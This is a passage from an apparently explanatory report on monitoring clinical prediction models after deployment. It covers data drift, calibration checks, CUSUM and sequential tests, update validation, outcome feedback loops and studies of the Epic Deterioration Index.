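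| Concept drift | P(*Y* \| *X*) | P(*X*), in the strict definition | A new guideline changes who counts as having the disease |

Real changes rarely fit a single category. The US Veterans Health Administration uses an algorithm called CAN to find patients at high risk of hospitalisation or death. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that CAN's sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) worsened between 2016 and 2021 and its false positive rate rose, with pronounced changes during the pandemic. PPV fell partly because the outcome became less common. That change alone, known as label shift, would not have affected sensitivity or the false positive rate, so the mix of patients probably mattered too. The drift also affected a palliative care quality measure that relies on identifying high-risk patients, so it could have changed hospitals'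 measured performance as well as which patients they helped.

### Checking the inputs

Input checks come first because they don't require outcome data. The Mayo Clinic has used them in live care to monitor Control Tower, a model it introduced in 2018 to find inpatients who may need palliative care. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) describes two years of this work. The model had 126 inputs and ran about 80,000 times a day. Four data scientists took monthly turns checking a dashboard every Monday and Thursday. Each check lasted 5 to 10 minutes if nothing was wrong.

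The dashboard compared the past two weeks with the training data. A common measure for a numerical input is the standardised difference,

*d* = (recent mean − training mean) / standard deviation.

The team also used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

*D* = maximum over *x* of |share of recent values ≤ *x* − share of training values ≤ *x*|.

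The team ranked the inputs by their importance to the model, to investigate the shifts most likely to matter. It also tracked missing values, predicted risks and the number of predictions. A day with no predictions usually means that something has broken.

These checks found a fault that doctors might never have noticed. The model seemed to be receiving fewer and fewer results for troponin, a marker of heart damage, because the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that was not in the training data. The team correctly fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old input rather than retraining the model.

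A statistically significant shift may still be trivial. With 80,000 values in each sample, a KS test at the 5% level detects a shift once *D* reaches about 0.007, a gap of less than one percentage point. Control Tower also rescored patients every four hours, so many of its predictions were for the same people and carried less information than the independent values the test assumes. Someone still has to decide how large a shift matters. Faust and colleagues note that one analyst might ignore a 5% shift that another would want to act on, so the team discussed shifts by email.

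Input checks can't show whether predictions are right. The Mayo team had planned to collect data on which patients later received palliative care, but other work took priority, and it never monitored concept drift. The team reports that the average predicted risk rose by 0.005% a day and calls the trend functionally small. If that means percentage points, the average rose by almost four points over two years, which could matter when most patients' scores are close to zero. Without outcome data, the team couldn't tell whether patients had become sicker or the scores had become too high.

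According to *Improving time to palliative care review with predictive modeling*, the protocol for Control Tower's trial, an operator reviewed the predictions and recorded an assessment. Comparing scores with those assessments over time could have been a partial check. It might have revealed a growing disagreement, although the operator had seen the scores first.

An image reader has no list of laboratory values to chart. The Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS) converts each chest X-ray into a set of numbers and measures how unusual the combination is with Hotelling's *T*²:

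*T*² = (*x* − *m*)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*x* − *m*),

where *x* holds the numbers for one image, *m* holds their averages and *S* describes how they vary together. "Federated" means that each hospital processes its own images and shares only summaries. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested it with two commercial X-ray readers at two NHS trusts in the UK. They used stored images, and some of them work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

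At one trust, FAMOS flagged 78 of 898 images. That count alone is little evidence of change, because the researchers based the threshold on the 90th percentile of the scores, which would flag somewhat under a tenth of images even if nothing had changed. The reasons for the flags are more informative, since most of the flagged images had a recognisable quality problem, usually a badly positioned patient, which a radiographer can correct. But the flags don't necessarily identify the AI's errors, because it can read an unusual image correctly and misread an ordinary one.

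### Calibration over time

Once outcomes arrive, a hospital can check whether predicted risks still match them. The simplest measure is

observed-to-expected ratio = (number of patients with the outcome) / (sum of all patients' predicted risks).

Suppose the average predicted risk among 1,000 patients is 10%, so the model predicts that 100 will deteriorate, but 130 do. The ratio of observed to predicted cases is 1.3, and a displayed risk of 10% now corresponds to an actual risk closer to 13%. The nurse in the earlier example, who wanted an alert whenever a patient's risk exceeded 11%, would now miss some of those alerts even though nobody has changed the threshold.

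The AUC can stay the same while a model's predicted risks move away from the observed ones, because raising everyone's risk in proportion leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study that followed seven models of acute kidney injury for nine years. The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks became less accurate.

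A ratio close to 1 can also hide errors that cancel out, such as predicted risks that are too high for young patients and too low for old ones. Analysts should therefore calculate the ratio separately for each patient group and band of predicted risk. A model can also be perfectly calibrated for the wrong target, such as cost.

### The shortage of labels

Calibration and PPV require labels, which record whether each patient had the outcome. The health record supplies some labels, such as deaths, but a clinician usually has to judge whether an alert was worth a nurse's time.

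Suppose a tool's PPV has been 30%, and the hospital wants to know if it drops to 20%. Staff would then face four false alarms for every true one instead of 2.3. The number of alerts that reviewers must read is

*n* = [*z*₁√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₀ is 0.3 and *p*₁ is 0.2. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall, *z*₂ is 0.84. That gives

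*n* = (1.96 × 0.458 + 0.84 × 0.4)² / 0.1² ≈ 150.

At 20 reviews a month, this takes over seven months. If the tool gives 200 alerts a month, staff will have handled about 150 extra false alarms by then.

The calculation also assumes that the original 30% is exact. If it comes from a sample, the hospital needs to review about 290 alerts from each period. Confirming a smaller fall, such as CHARTwatch's 3.4 points, would take about 1,400 alerts. If a fifth of the alerts come at night, a reviewer reading 20 random alerts a month would need more than three years to detect the 10-point fall on the night shift alone. Reading extra night-time alerts would shorten this.

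Free labels, such as billing codes for sepsis, are quicker to collect, but they can only show whether a model still predicts its proxy.

Some teams monitor other signs while they wait for patient outcomes. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* describes a model in live use at a US academic medical centre that predicts which cancer patients will visit an emergency department within 30 days. The team tracked "leading" indicators, such as data quality and the model's behaviour, before the 30 days were up, and "lagging" indicators once the outcomes were known. Leading indicators can prompt an earlier investigation, but they can't replace the outcomes.

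### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a measure over time, with limits that ordinary variation should seldom cross. For a proportion *p* based on *n* cases, the usual limits are

*p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a PPV of 30% and 20 reviewed alerts a month, the control chart's lower limit falls just below zero, so the chart could never signal a fall, even in a month when every alert was wrong. Control charts work much better for events that a usage log records in large numbers. With 1,000 alerts a month and an override rate of 90%, the limits are about 87% and 93%.

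A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small pieces of evidence until they amount to a signal. After each reviewed alert, the analyst calculates

new total = max(0, old total + *w*),

where *w* is the logarithm of how much likelier the result is at a PPV of 20% than at 30%. A false alarm adds ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.13. A true alert subtracts 0.41. If the PPV is still 30%, ten alerts lower the total by 0.28 on average, unless it is already at zero. If the PPV has dropped to 20%, they raise it by 0.26. The chart signals when the total passes a limit, which analysts often choose by simulation to keep false signals rare. Because the total never goes below zero, a long run of good results can't mask a later decline.

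FAMOS applies a similar chart to the findings that an AI reports, and adjusts for each patient's age and sex. If *p* is the expected probability that the AI will report a finding, the chart for a doubling of the odds uses

*w* = ln 2 − ln(1 + *p*) if the AI reports it, and *w* = −ln(1 + *p*) if it doesn't.

The less likely a finding was, the more it adds to the chart's score. A report that had a 5% chance of occurring adds 0.64, while one that had a 50% chance adds 0.29. A second chart tests for a halving of the odds.

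In the stored X-rays from one NHS trust, the charts gave four signals. They indicated that one product had begun to over-report a type of lung opacity and under-report two findings in the aorta, and that the other had begun to over-report masses in the middle of the chest. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false signal, and the researchers did not correct for running many charts at once. If the two products reported 40 findings between them, with two charts for each finding, about four false signals would be expected. There were no correct answers to check the products against, so a real increase in disease could look like over-reporting.

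There were no results for the other trust because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted them. A hospital that needs seven months of reviews to detect a change has to keep its records for more than a month.

Luis and colleagues also measured whether people came to agree with the AI more often. Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected its output on 180 X-rays, spread over ten sessions in three months. At one trust, agreement started at about 72% and did not rise. At the other, the researchers' statistical model implies an increase from about 70% to 83%, although no individual reader's CUSUM crossed its limit. The readers may have developed automation bias, or they may have learned when the AI was reliable. The study can't distinguish these explanations because it had no correct answers for the X-rays.

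### Looking at the data repeatedly

Checking every month also makes false signals more likely. If analysts rerun an ordinary 5% test each time new data arrive, the chance of at least one false signal rises to about 14% after five tests and 19% after ten. Sequential tests use limits set in advance to account for this repeated testing.

The classic example, the sequential probability ratio test, adds up the same values of *w* as the CUSUM but lets the total go below zero. If α is the accepted chance of a false signal and β the chance of missing a real fall, the analyst

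- reports a fall when the total reaches ln[(1 − β)/α], and
- reports no fall when it drops to ln[β/(1 − α)].

In the PPV example, the two-sided 5% test allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly reporting a fall, so α is 0.025. With β at 0.2, the limits are 3.47 and −1.58. If the PPV has already fallen to 20%, the test needs about 95 alerts on average instead of 150. At 20 reviews a month, that saves nearly three months, though an unlucky run could take longer than the ordinary test.

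The test assumes that the PPV stays constant while it runs. If the PPV is fine in January and falls in June, the test may have already stopped in March with a result of no fall, and the hospital would need to start it again. A CUSUM handles this better because it restarts the search whenever its total returns to zero.

Hospitals that monitor many inputs and patient groups also need to limit the false signals from all these tests together. Dolin and colleagues point to newer methods that do this and remain valid whenever someone looks. They also recommend testing whether performance has fallen by more than a margin τ that would matter clinically:

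performance before − performance now > τ.

A large hospital then won't raise an alarm over a tiny difference just because it has enough data to detect it.

### Using other models as a check

The Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM), developed at Stanford, estimates whether a single prediction is reliable without waiting for a label. It runs five separately trained models alongside a commercial product that detects brain bleeds. The radiologist can be more confident in the result if all five agree with the product, and can look again or ask a colleague if few do. The EMM needs only the scan and the product's output, so it works even when the vendor won't reveal how the product works.

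The developers tested the EMM on nearly 3,000 stored studies. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the product found a bleed, warnings of low confidence improved overall accuracy regardless of how common bleeds were. When it found none, the benefit depended on prevalence, and false warnings often outweighed the gains where bleeds were rare.

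Suppose the product clears 1,000 scans, 10 of which contain a bleed. A monitor that catches 6 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the others would produce about 50 false warnings, or about eight for every bleed it finds. Some radiologists would accept that rate and others wouldn't, so users need to agree on a threshold for the monitor itself.

The EMM tended to fail on scans that were also hard for radiologists, such as those with very faint bleeds. Its five models can have the same weakness and give the same wrong answer with high confidence. The EMM's performance also differed by gender, age and race. Each new use requires labelled data to train the models. A hospital could track average agreement each month to detect drift, but a new scanner might affect all six models in the same way and leave agreement unchanged.

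### Re-running fixed cases after an update

When a supplier replaces a model, the change happens on a particular day, and the hospital can run both versions on the same cases. It needs a reference set with agreed answers, which the supplier should not use for training. If *b* is the number of cases that only the old version gets right, and *c* the number that only the new version gets right, then

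change in accuracy = (*c* − *b*) / (number of cases).

McNemar's test for whether the change could be due to chance uses

(*c* − *b*)² / (*b* + *c*),

which must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. Suppose that on 200 cases, the new version corrects 12 of the old one's mistakes and makes 10 new ones. Accuracy rises by one percentage point and the test statistic is 0.18, so the versions look equivalent. But 22 patients would get a different result. Reviewers should read the 10 new mistakes. If most concern patients who have declined surgery, the update has introduced a conflict that the average conceals.

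Guan and colleagues cite a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions several months apart and got different answers to 25.5% of them, though some of the difference may have been random variation. Shah and colleagues report that Canvas Medical requires every proposed change to the note-writing tool Hyperscribe to be run through the full set of test cases before release.

AEGIS turns this kind of test into a set of release rules. Newsbeast reports that *npj Digital Medicine* published the framework on 13 October 2026. In the March preprint, Afdideh and colleagues describe a fixed "Golden" set of cases that is never used for training. Each new batch of data is used first to check for drift and then for training. The rules then determine whether the retrained model is approved, approved with extra monitoring, sent for clinical review or rejected. A separate alarm warns if the version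 already in use seems unsafe, because the old model can still be unsafe after a bad update is rejected.

The researchers tested AEGIS only on stored data. They trained a series of sepsis models on the intensive care records of 20,336 patients, 4,067 of whom formed the Golden set, and deliberately altered some later batches to trigger each decision. The first model detected 72.3% of sepsis cases. Another detected 70.2% and went to clinical review because its detection rate had dropped by more than the permitted 1.5 points. AEGIS rejected a model trained on badly corrupted data, which detected 42.8%.

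AEGIS also approved a model that, by the preprint's stated rule, should have gone to review. This model came right after the one sent for review and detected an even lower share of cases, 69.7%. The test shows that AEGIS can produce every type of decision, but not that its decisions are always correct.

Another approved model shows how an update can change the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms without anyone deciding to change it. Its sensitivity was 82.4%, well above the first model's, but its specificity had fallen from 93.3% to 85.6%. If 8.8% of patients had sepsis, as in the first training set, it would find about 9 more cases per 1,000 patients and raise about 70 more false alarms. PPV would fall from 51% to 36%. About eight extra false alarms for each extra case may be acceptable, but AEGIS approved the model because its specificity was above the 60% minimum, and nobody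 asked the nurses about the trade-off.

The second test of AEGIS used brain scans and involved a real change in patients. The researchers began with scans taken after treatment, then added scans taken before surgery. They scored each model by how closely its outline of the tumour core matched the experts', where 1 is a perfect match. As the pre-surgery scans accumulated, the score on new batches rose as high as 0.93, while the score on the post-treatment Golden set fell from 0.74 to about 0.70. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills as it learns from new data. AEGIS rejected the later models.

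The right model depends on which patients the hospital treats. A clinic that follows people after treatment would want the older model, while a surgical unit might be better off with a rejected one. A fixed set of cases continues to reflect the priorities of the people who chose it. Hospitals should add cases as their patients and treatments change, and report results on old and new cases separately so they can still compare versions.

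### Tools that learn while in use

A model that keeps learning may never stay the same long enough for a full audit. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes three apps that learned from participants during clinical trials. HeartSteps decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity. Oralytics decides twice a day whether to send a prompt about toothbrushing. MiWaves, which is for people trying to use less cannabis, also decides twice a day whether to send a prompt.

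In each app, one part of the algorithm updates its estimates of what works, and another uses the latest estimates to decide whether to send a message. The same person in the same situation might therefore get a message on Monday and none on Friday. To investigate a complaint, the developer needs the inputs, the code version and the state of the model at the time of the decision. Ghosh and colleagues recommend replaying stored states to check that they reproduce the original decisions. Replaying them is harder when the algorithm runs on a phone or watch, which may lack the space to keep a full record.

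The hospital or developer can also run the current model on fixed reference cases every night and compare its decisions with those of a frozen copy. If the differences exceed agreed limits, the frozen copy can replace the current model while someone investigates. Setting these limits is difficult because the model has to depart from the frozen copy to learn anything useful.

Learning can make a conflict of objectives worse. Suppose a developer rewards an app each time someone opens a message. The app may learn to send messages when people are bored and likely to open them, although a prompt before a walk home would do more for their health. A locked model with a poor target keeps making the same kind of mistake, but this app would get better at pursuing the wrong goal. A chart of opened messages would show steady improvement. Monitoring therefore has to include a measure that the model isn't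 learning from, such as weekly activity or whether participants find the messages a burden. The messages also influence the behaviour the app learns from, which the next section covers.

### When the users' aims change

Drift in the inputs often does no harm. If a ward starts admitting more men, a check on the inputs may flag the change, but nobody needs to act if the model works equally well for men and women.

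A tool can also stop meeting its users' needs even when its data have not drifted. Suppose a hospital reduces its night staff from six nurses to four. The deterioration alert still has a PPV of 20%, its inputs and calibration are unchanged, and the control charts show no change. But each nurse now has to answer 50% more alerts and may no longer accept as many false alarms for each deteriorating patient the tool detects.

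A new treatment option can have a similar effect. For example, a hospital might use a readmission score to choose which heart failure patients get a weekly call from a nurse, then replace the calls with a home monitoring kit that helps only patients who can use it. The score may predict readmission as well as before, but doctors now want to know who would benefit from the kit.

Dolin and colleagues' proposed scheme would miss both problems, because it tests a model's performance only after detecting a change in the data. Even a fixed formula can come into conflict with its users this way. For example, hospitals began to challenge the kidney function equation's adjustment for race.

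Hospitals therefore need some triggers for review that don't depend on data, such as a new treatment, a revised guideline, a change in staffing or a new group of users. After any of these, someone should ask users again what they want from the tool and how many false alarms they would accept. Reviewers can then apply the new standard to alerts they have already read, if they recorded both whether each alert was right and what happened to the patient.

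## What if the tool changes the outcomes used to judge it?

When staff respond to a deterioration alert in time and the patient recovers, the record contains an alert with no deterioration after it, just as it would after a false alarm. This is an example of outcome feedback, in which the tool's advice changes treatment and therefore changes the outcomes that analysts later use to judge or retrain the tool. Outcome feedback differs from ordinary drift, which would happen even if nobody used the tool.

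Suppose 100 of 1,000 ward patients would deteriorate if nobody acted on the alerts. The tool flags 60 of them, along with 100 patients who would have been fine. Staff respond, and treatment prevents deterioration in 30 of the 60.

| | Nobody acts on alerts | Staff act on alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged patients who don't | 100 | 130 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 40 |
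| PPV | 37.5% | 19% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |

Deterioration has fallen from 100 patients to 70, yet both measures of accuracy are worse. If the model was well calibrated before, the observed-to-expected ratio is now 0.7, and a CUSUM chart set to detect a fall in PPV would probably signal. A hospital that switched off the alert for these reasons would no longer prevent those 30 cases of deterioration. Some of the fall in CHARTwatch's PPV after launch could have come from outcome feedback, although the pandemic was also changing the ward.

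A tool can also look better than it is if its alerts influence staff decisions that are recorded as outcomes. The Epic Deterioration Index (EDI), a score built into Epic's record software, predicts a combined outcome of a rapid response call, transfer to intensive care, cardiac arrest or death, according to The Hospitalist. If every alert automatically led to a rapid response call, the measured PPV would be 100%, even if all the patients were well.

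The second version of Epic's sepsis model carries a similar risk when its alerts are live. If an alert leads clinicians to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case under Sepsis-3.

### Forecasts that make themselves come true

Feedback is more dangerous when a forecast of a poor outcome leads doctors to treat a patient less. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a cancer centre that wants to spare dying patients the side effects of unnecessary radiotherapy. The centre uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the longest expected survival. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner but respond better to radiation, so the centre stops treating the patients who would have benefited.

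Suppose there are 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 50 of the first group and 60 of the second survive six months. If the patients with fast-growing tumours don't get it, only 30 of them survive that long, so 20 more patients die. Yet the model's AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.65, because the two groups' outcomes are further apart.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues give a real example of this danger, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid over-treating patients with a poor outlook. CHARTwatch could create a milder form of the problem, because its daily list can lead to palliative care, one of the outcomes it predicts. A patient may want less treatment, but the accuracy figures would look just as good if nobody had asked.

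Whether a change in AUC is good depends on how doctors treated patients before the model was introduced. Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyze this in a simple setting where the hospital used to treat everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups.

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated no one | Treats patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Harm | Benefit |
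| Treated everyone | Treats only patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated no one | Treats patients likely to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated everyone | Treats only patients likely to do well | Harm | Benefit |

Hospitals seldom start from treating everyone or no one, so the table is more useful as a warning than as a test. In the paper's numerical experiments, some harmful models had a rising AUC even without the assumption of extreme treatment effects.

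Calibration reveals the problem in the radiotherapy case better than the AUC does. Based on the old records, the model predicts that half of patients with fast-growing tumours will survive, but now only 30% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a more general result. In their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. An observed-to-expected ratio that stays at 1 is therefore less reassuring than it seems for a tool meant to change care. A hospital can check which way the ratio moves in each group, but a change in how sick the patients are could also move it, so the hospital also needs to track who gets treated.

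### Retraining on influenced data

A falling PPV may prompt a hospital to retrain the model, which can do more damage than leaving it alone. Suppose the hospital in the first example wants an alert whenever a patient's risk exceeds 25%. Patients like the 160 the model flags have a 37.5% risk of deteriorating if nobody acts, but after a year of successful treatment, the records show that only 19% of them deteriorate. A model retrained on those records gives such patients a score of 19% and stops alerting their doctors. Without the alert, that score is far too low, and 30 more patients deteriorate the following year than the year before. Retraining the model on the new records brings the alert back.

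*AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (I.M. Matters, 2023) describes how Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects using 130,000 intensive care admissions. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days. A mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. A mortality model built after the hospital began using a kidney injury model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Even the smallest loss from retraining matters, because a model whose specificity fell from 90% to about 81% would raise nearly twice as many false alarms.

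These losses are simulated, and a real hospital's would depend on how often staff act on the predictions and how well the treatment works. The second and third scenarios still matter in practice, because a model can deteriorate after another department launches one, even if its own team never retrains it. HealthDay (2023) reports the researchers' conclusion that no updating method works everywhere. They recommend simulating the updating plan at each hospital. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* stresses the need to track which patients the predictions affected, which a usage log that records only the score cannot show.

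Later research has not resolved this problem. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a study of emergency triage using stored records, acknowledges that a patient with an urgent score may have received rapid treatment that prevented harm, making a correct score look wrong. The researchers limited the problem by allowing their software to make scores more urgent but never less. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, which draws its cases from eye care, argues that academic medicine still has no systematic science of retraining.

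van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest building a different kind of model, one that predicts each patient's outcome under each treatment. Treating the patient would not then make the model's "without treatment" prediction wrong. But someone still has to check that prediction, and the treated patient's record cannot show what would have happened otherwise.

### Estimating what would have happened

The simplest remedy is to judge the model only on untreated patients. This works if doctors choose whom to treat more or less at random, but they usually treat the patients who look ill. Suppose that of the 160 flagged patients, 80 look ill and 80 look well. Without treatment, 48 of those who look ill (60%) and 12 of those who look well (15%) would deteriorate. Doctors treat 60 of the first group and 20 of the second.

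Among the 80 untreated patients, 12 who looked ill and 9 who looked well deteriorate, so the PPV in this group is 26%. This is closer than the naive 19% to the true 37.5%, but it is still too low because doctors treated most of the patients at highest risk.

Weighting can correct for this. Doctors left a quarter of the ill-looking patients untreated, so each of those counts four times. They left three-quarters of the others untreated, so each counts 4/3 times. The estimate is then

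PPV without treatment = (12 × 4 + 9 × 4/3) / (20 × 4 + 60 × 4/3) = 60/160 = 37.5%.

The method, called inverse propensity weighting, depends on two assumptions. The first is that the record contains everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. If doctors treated patients whose skin looked grey, and nobody recorded skin colour, the weights will be wrong. The second, called positivity, is that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated. If doctors had treated all 80 ill-looking patients, there would be no untreated ones to count. Even if they had treated 95%, each untreated patient would represent 20, and one unusual case could change the result a lot.

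The apps that learn when to send prompts have the same problem. If an app stops prompting someone who ignored its first few messages, it also stops collecting data on whether prompts would help that person later. Developers can avoid this by keeping the probability of a prompt between, say, 20% and 80%, but the app will then sometimes send messages that it predicts will be useless.

### A causal monitoring plan

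In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (2023), Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, several of them at the FDA, work through a complete plan for monitoring a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the predicted risk, a doctor either books a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge or sends the patient home without one.

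They begin by defining what to monitor. Let *Y*(0) be whether the hospital would readmit the patient without follow-up, and *Y*(1) whether it would do so with follow-up. The record contains only one of these for each patient. The PPV for treatment *a* is

P(*Y*(*a*) = 1 | the model predicts readmission under treatment *a*).

If follow-up works and doctors offer it mainly to high-risk patients, the PPV calculated directly from the records will be too low. The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who avoid readmission, will be too high.

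The next decision is how strict the monitoring should be. A hospital could require the average PPV and NPV to stay above set limits, or apply limits to each patient group separately. An even stricter option is to check that the predicted risks are not more extreme than the true risks for any group. The average is easiest to explain to a committee but can hide a decline in one group.

Feng and colleagues draw a causal diagram in which the patient's condition, the model's prediction and outside factors all influence the doctor's choice, which in turn influences readmission. They also list other ways the model could distort its own evaluation. Doctors might consult it only for difficult cases, insurers might vary coverage with the predicted risk, and emergency staff might be more willing to readmit patients the model had labelled high-risk.

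The hospital can use the diagram to decide what data it needs. If it randomises follow-up appointments, it knows each patient's chance of getting one and can use the exact weights. If doctors choose freely, the hospital has to estimate those chances, which requires a study after launch but before monitoring. It also has to assume that the record contains the reasons for the doctors' choices. Positivity becomes harder to satisfy as the model gets more accurate, because doctors who trust it treat nearly everyone it flags.

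Finally, the hospital puts the weighted results on a CUSUM chart. To monitor PPV without follow-up, each patient for whom the model predicts readmission adds

*c* − (1 if readmitted without follow-up, otherwise 0) / (chance of no follow-up),

where *c* is the lowest acceptable PPV. With *c* at 0.3 and a 25% chance of no follow-up, a readmission without follow-up adds 0.3 − 4 = −3.7, and every other result adds 0.3. The additions average zero when the PPV is exactly 30%, and the total climbs if it falls. One readmission cancels out about 12 other patients, so the chart can be slow to separate a real decline from chance.

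Feng and colleagues compared the options in simulations where patients' risk suddenly changed. The chart that ignored feedback detected the change fastest when it affected everyone, partly because PPV had already dropped when doctors began using the model, but was among the slowest in some other cases. Of the methods that allowed for feedback, checking for over-extreme risks was consistently the most likely to detect the change. Randomising treatment helped when the change affected patients with follow-up, but slowed detection when it affected patients without it, because randomisation left fewer of them to observe.

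They conclude that it would be reasonable to check the readmission model for predicted risks that are too extreme, using records of doctors' ordinary choices. This check needs neither weights nor a preliminary study. But its result is harder to interpret than a PPV, and a small group of patients whose predicted risks were wrong from the start can set off an alarm. The hospital still has to assume that the record explains the doctors' choices, which it can't verify from the record.

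### Withholding alerts at random

Random withholding removes the need for that assumption. The software still calculates every score, but it hides a random share of the alerts from staff. This is less drastic than randomising treatment, since doctors can still treat a patient whose alert they did not see. The comparison therefore measures what the alert adds to ordinary care:

effect of the alert = (share who deteriorate with it) − (share who deteriorate without it).

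If staff in the running example would not have noticed these patients without the alert, it reduces the deterioration rate from 37.5% to 19%, or about 19 fewer deteriorations per 100 alerts. Hiding one alert in ten would affect 16 of the 160 flagged patients, and about three more would deteriorate. To estimate the PPV to within 8 percentage points, the hospital would have to hide about 150 alerts, and 28 more patients would deteriorate as a result.

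Withholding alerts would be hard to justify if the hospital knew they were this effective, but it usually doesn't. Showing every alert isn't necessarily safer, because an alert that changes nothing takes up staff time and one that leads to unnecessary treatment does harm. Withholding is easiest to defend when there is real doubt about the benefit, patients continue to get ordinary care, and an independent group can stop the study early. It is also defensible when the response team can't see everyone. A team with time for 20 of the 30 patients flagged each day could see the sickest first and choose at random among the rest.

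Once good trials have shown that an alert prevents deaths in similar hospitals, withholding it from high-risk patients just to keep a PPV up to date is much harder to defend. The hospital could withhold it only from patients just above the threshold, who have less to lose, though the results might not apply to sicker patients. It could also measure PPV in silent mode before launch, when no patient would be getting the alert anyway, but this baseline gradually goes out of date. Patients can rarely consent to each hidden alert, so an ethics committee has to decide whether general notice is enough.

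### Staggered roll-outs and alert thresholds

Health systems usually launch a tool in some wards before others, so the wards still waiting can serve as a comparison. Randomizing the launch order makes this comparison fairer than starting with the most eager wards. Analysts must still allow for changes over time, because the wards that launch late contribute most of the pre-launch data.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (2020) evaluated a programme in which nurses working remotely reviewed the records of high-risk patients and contacted rapid response teams. It compared patients at hospitals using the programme with patients who reached the same alert threshold at hospitals still waiting for it. The adjusted relative risk of death was 0.84 for patients at the hospitals using the programme. Because the programme included the nurses' review,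 a hospital that bought only the software might not get the same result.

Another option is to compare patients on either side of the alert threshold. Someone who scores just above it is probably about as ill as someone who scores just below, but only the first triggers an alert. The effect at the threshold is

(expected outcome just above) − (expected outcome just below).

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) used this method, called regression discontinuity, to study EDI alerts on four general medicine units at one academic hospital. Among 9,938 patients in 2021 and 2022, the intervention was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point reduction in the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. Staff training and general vigilance should affect patients on both sides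 of the threshold, so this design isolates the effect of the alert and the response to it better than most designs do.

Comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold and that staff don't influence which side a patient falls on, for example by repeating a blood pressure reading to bring the score down. The result applies only to patients near the threshold. Rapid response calls also depend partly on staff decisions, so fewer calls could mean that patients were healthier, or that nurses and doctors who had already met to discuss the alert saw less need to call.

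### The 11-hospital study of the Epic Deterioration Index

RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital system, announced the results of a larger EDI study, which Nahass, Hanna and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*. The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The software updated each patient's score every 15 minutes and automatically notified the rapid response team when the score reached the highest category. After the launch, deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Rapid response calls rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of these patients' hospital stays, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

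The rise in calls at RWJBarnabas would count as a failure under the outcome used in the threshold study, even though calls were the treatment. This is a good reason to judge such programmes by deaths or cardiac arrests instead of by how often staff step in.

Based on the raw percentages, the odds of death fell by about 24%. After adjustment for patients' risk they fell by 18%, so part of the raw difference came from a change in the patients. The adjustment may not have removed the whole effect of that change. If 231 of 1,000 high-risk patients died before the launch, adding 242 milder cases who all survived would lower the death rate to 18.6%, even if the tool saved no one. More frequent recording of vital signs could add such cases by catching brief high scores. Deaths as a share of all admissions would be a useful check. Deaths after discharge would be another, since moving dying patients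 to a hospice also reduces deaths in hospital.

Other programmes were changing care at the same time. AONL's *RWJBarnabus reduces patient mortality by 20%*, a notice from a US organisation for nurse leaders, credits a sepsis alert along with the EDI and mentions a new process for reviewing deaths. A comparison of the same hospitals before and after can't separate the effects of these programmes. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the health system had piloted the EDI at one hospital in May 2023 and at three more later that year. It may therefore have the data to compare hospitals using the EDI with those still waiting for it.

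The researchers attribute the benefit to a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts and automatic notifications. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, credited "the partnership around the algorithm". That is a fair reading, since the study's design makes it impossible to tell how much the algorithm contributed.

### Trials, and the share due to the model

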